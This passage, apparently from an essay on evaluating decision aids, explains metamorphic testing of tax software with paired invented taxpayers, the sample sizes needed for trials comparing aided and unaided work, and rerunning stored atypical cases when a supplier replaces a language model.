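A tester can compare the taxpayer who has 30,000 in wages and 10,000 in gains with an invented one who has 31,000 in wages and 9,000 in gains. Income above 10,000 is taxed at 20% if it is wages and 10% if it is gains, so the second taxpayer should owe 100 more. The worksheet gives 7,000 for both, so the tester knows it is wrong about at least one of them without working out either bill.

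A computer can generate thousands of such pairs. The same idea would have caught the error in the model-written code that looked for a spouse's date of birth under the wrong label. For a couple who owe Virginia tax, changing the spouse's age from 64 to 66 should lower the bill, but that code would have calculated the same bill for both ages.

A program that added 500 to every bill would pass the test on the twins, because the difference between their bills would still be right. Testers also have to know a rule exists before they can write a pair of cases for it, so an office that had forgotten the flat rate on gains would probably not think of the twins.

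Comparing answers won't show that a program failed to ask a question. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* recounts that the US National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, examined free filing programs for the 2005 tax year and found several that did not prompt users about provisions that could apply to them. Such a program might calculate perfectly from the information users entered. To find the omission, a tester has to act as a taxpayer who doesn't know what to mention.

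### Trials with and without the aid

Once an office knows where the aid is wrong, it can run the trial needed to apply the break-even formula, with an unaided group and separate results for typical and atypical cases. Adding the two sets of results together can hide the harm the aid does in atypical cases, as the overall count did in Levy and colleagues' experiment.

The smaller the loss the office wants to detect, the more atypical cases the trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 20%, as in the first section's invented office, a trial needs about 40 atypical cases in each group. To detect a drop from 50% to 40%, it needs nearly 400 in each group. Both figures apply only if every answer is independent, so a trial in which a few clerks each answer many cases needs more.

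Those cases should also expose several different faults in the aid, unlike the flight-planning experiment, which had only one problem where the aid gave clearly poor advice. Test conditions should be as close to ordinary work as possible. Buçinca and colleagues found signs that people put in more effort when they think aloud. The pilots in the flight-planning experiment all thought aloud, so they may have been more careful than a crew at the end of a long day.

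The atypical cases remain useful after the trial. Compton's program stores every case that led to a new rule and rejects any later rule that would change the conclusion on one of them. An office can't block changes in this way to a language model that its supplier replaces overnight. But it can run the atypical cases from the trial through the new version before staff use it, and warn them about any that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong.
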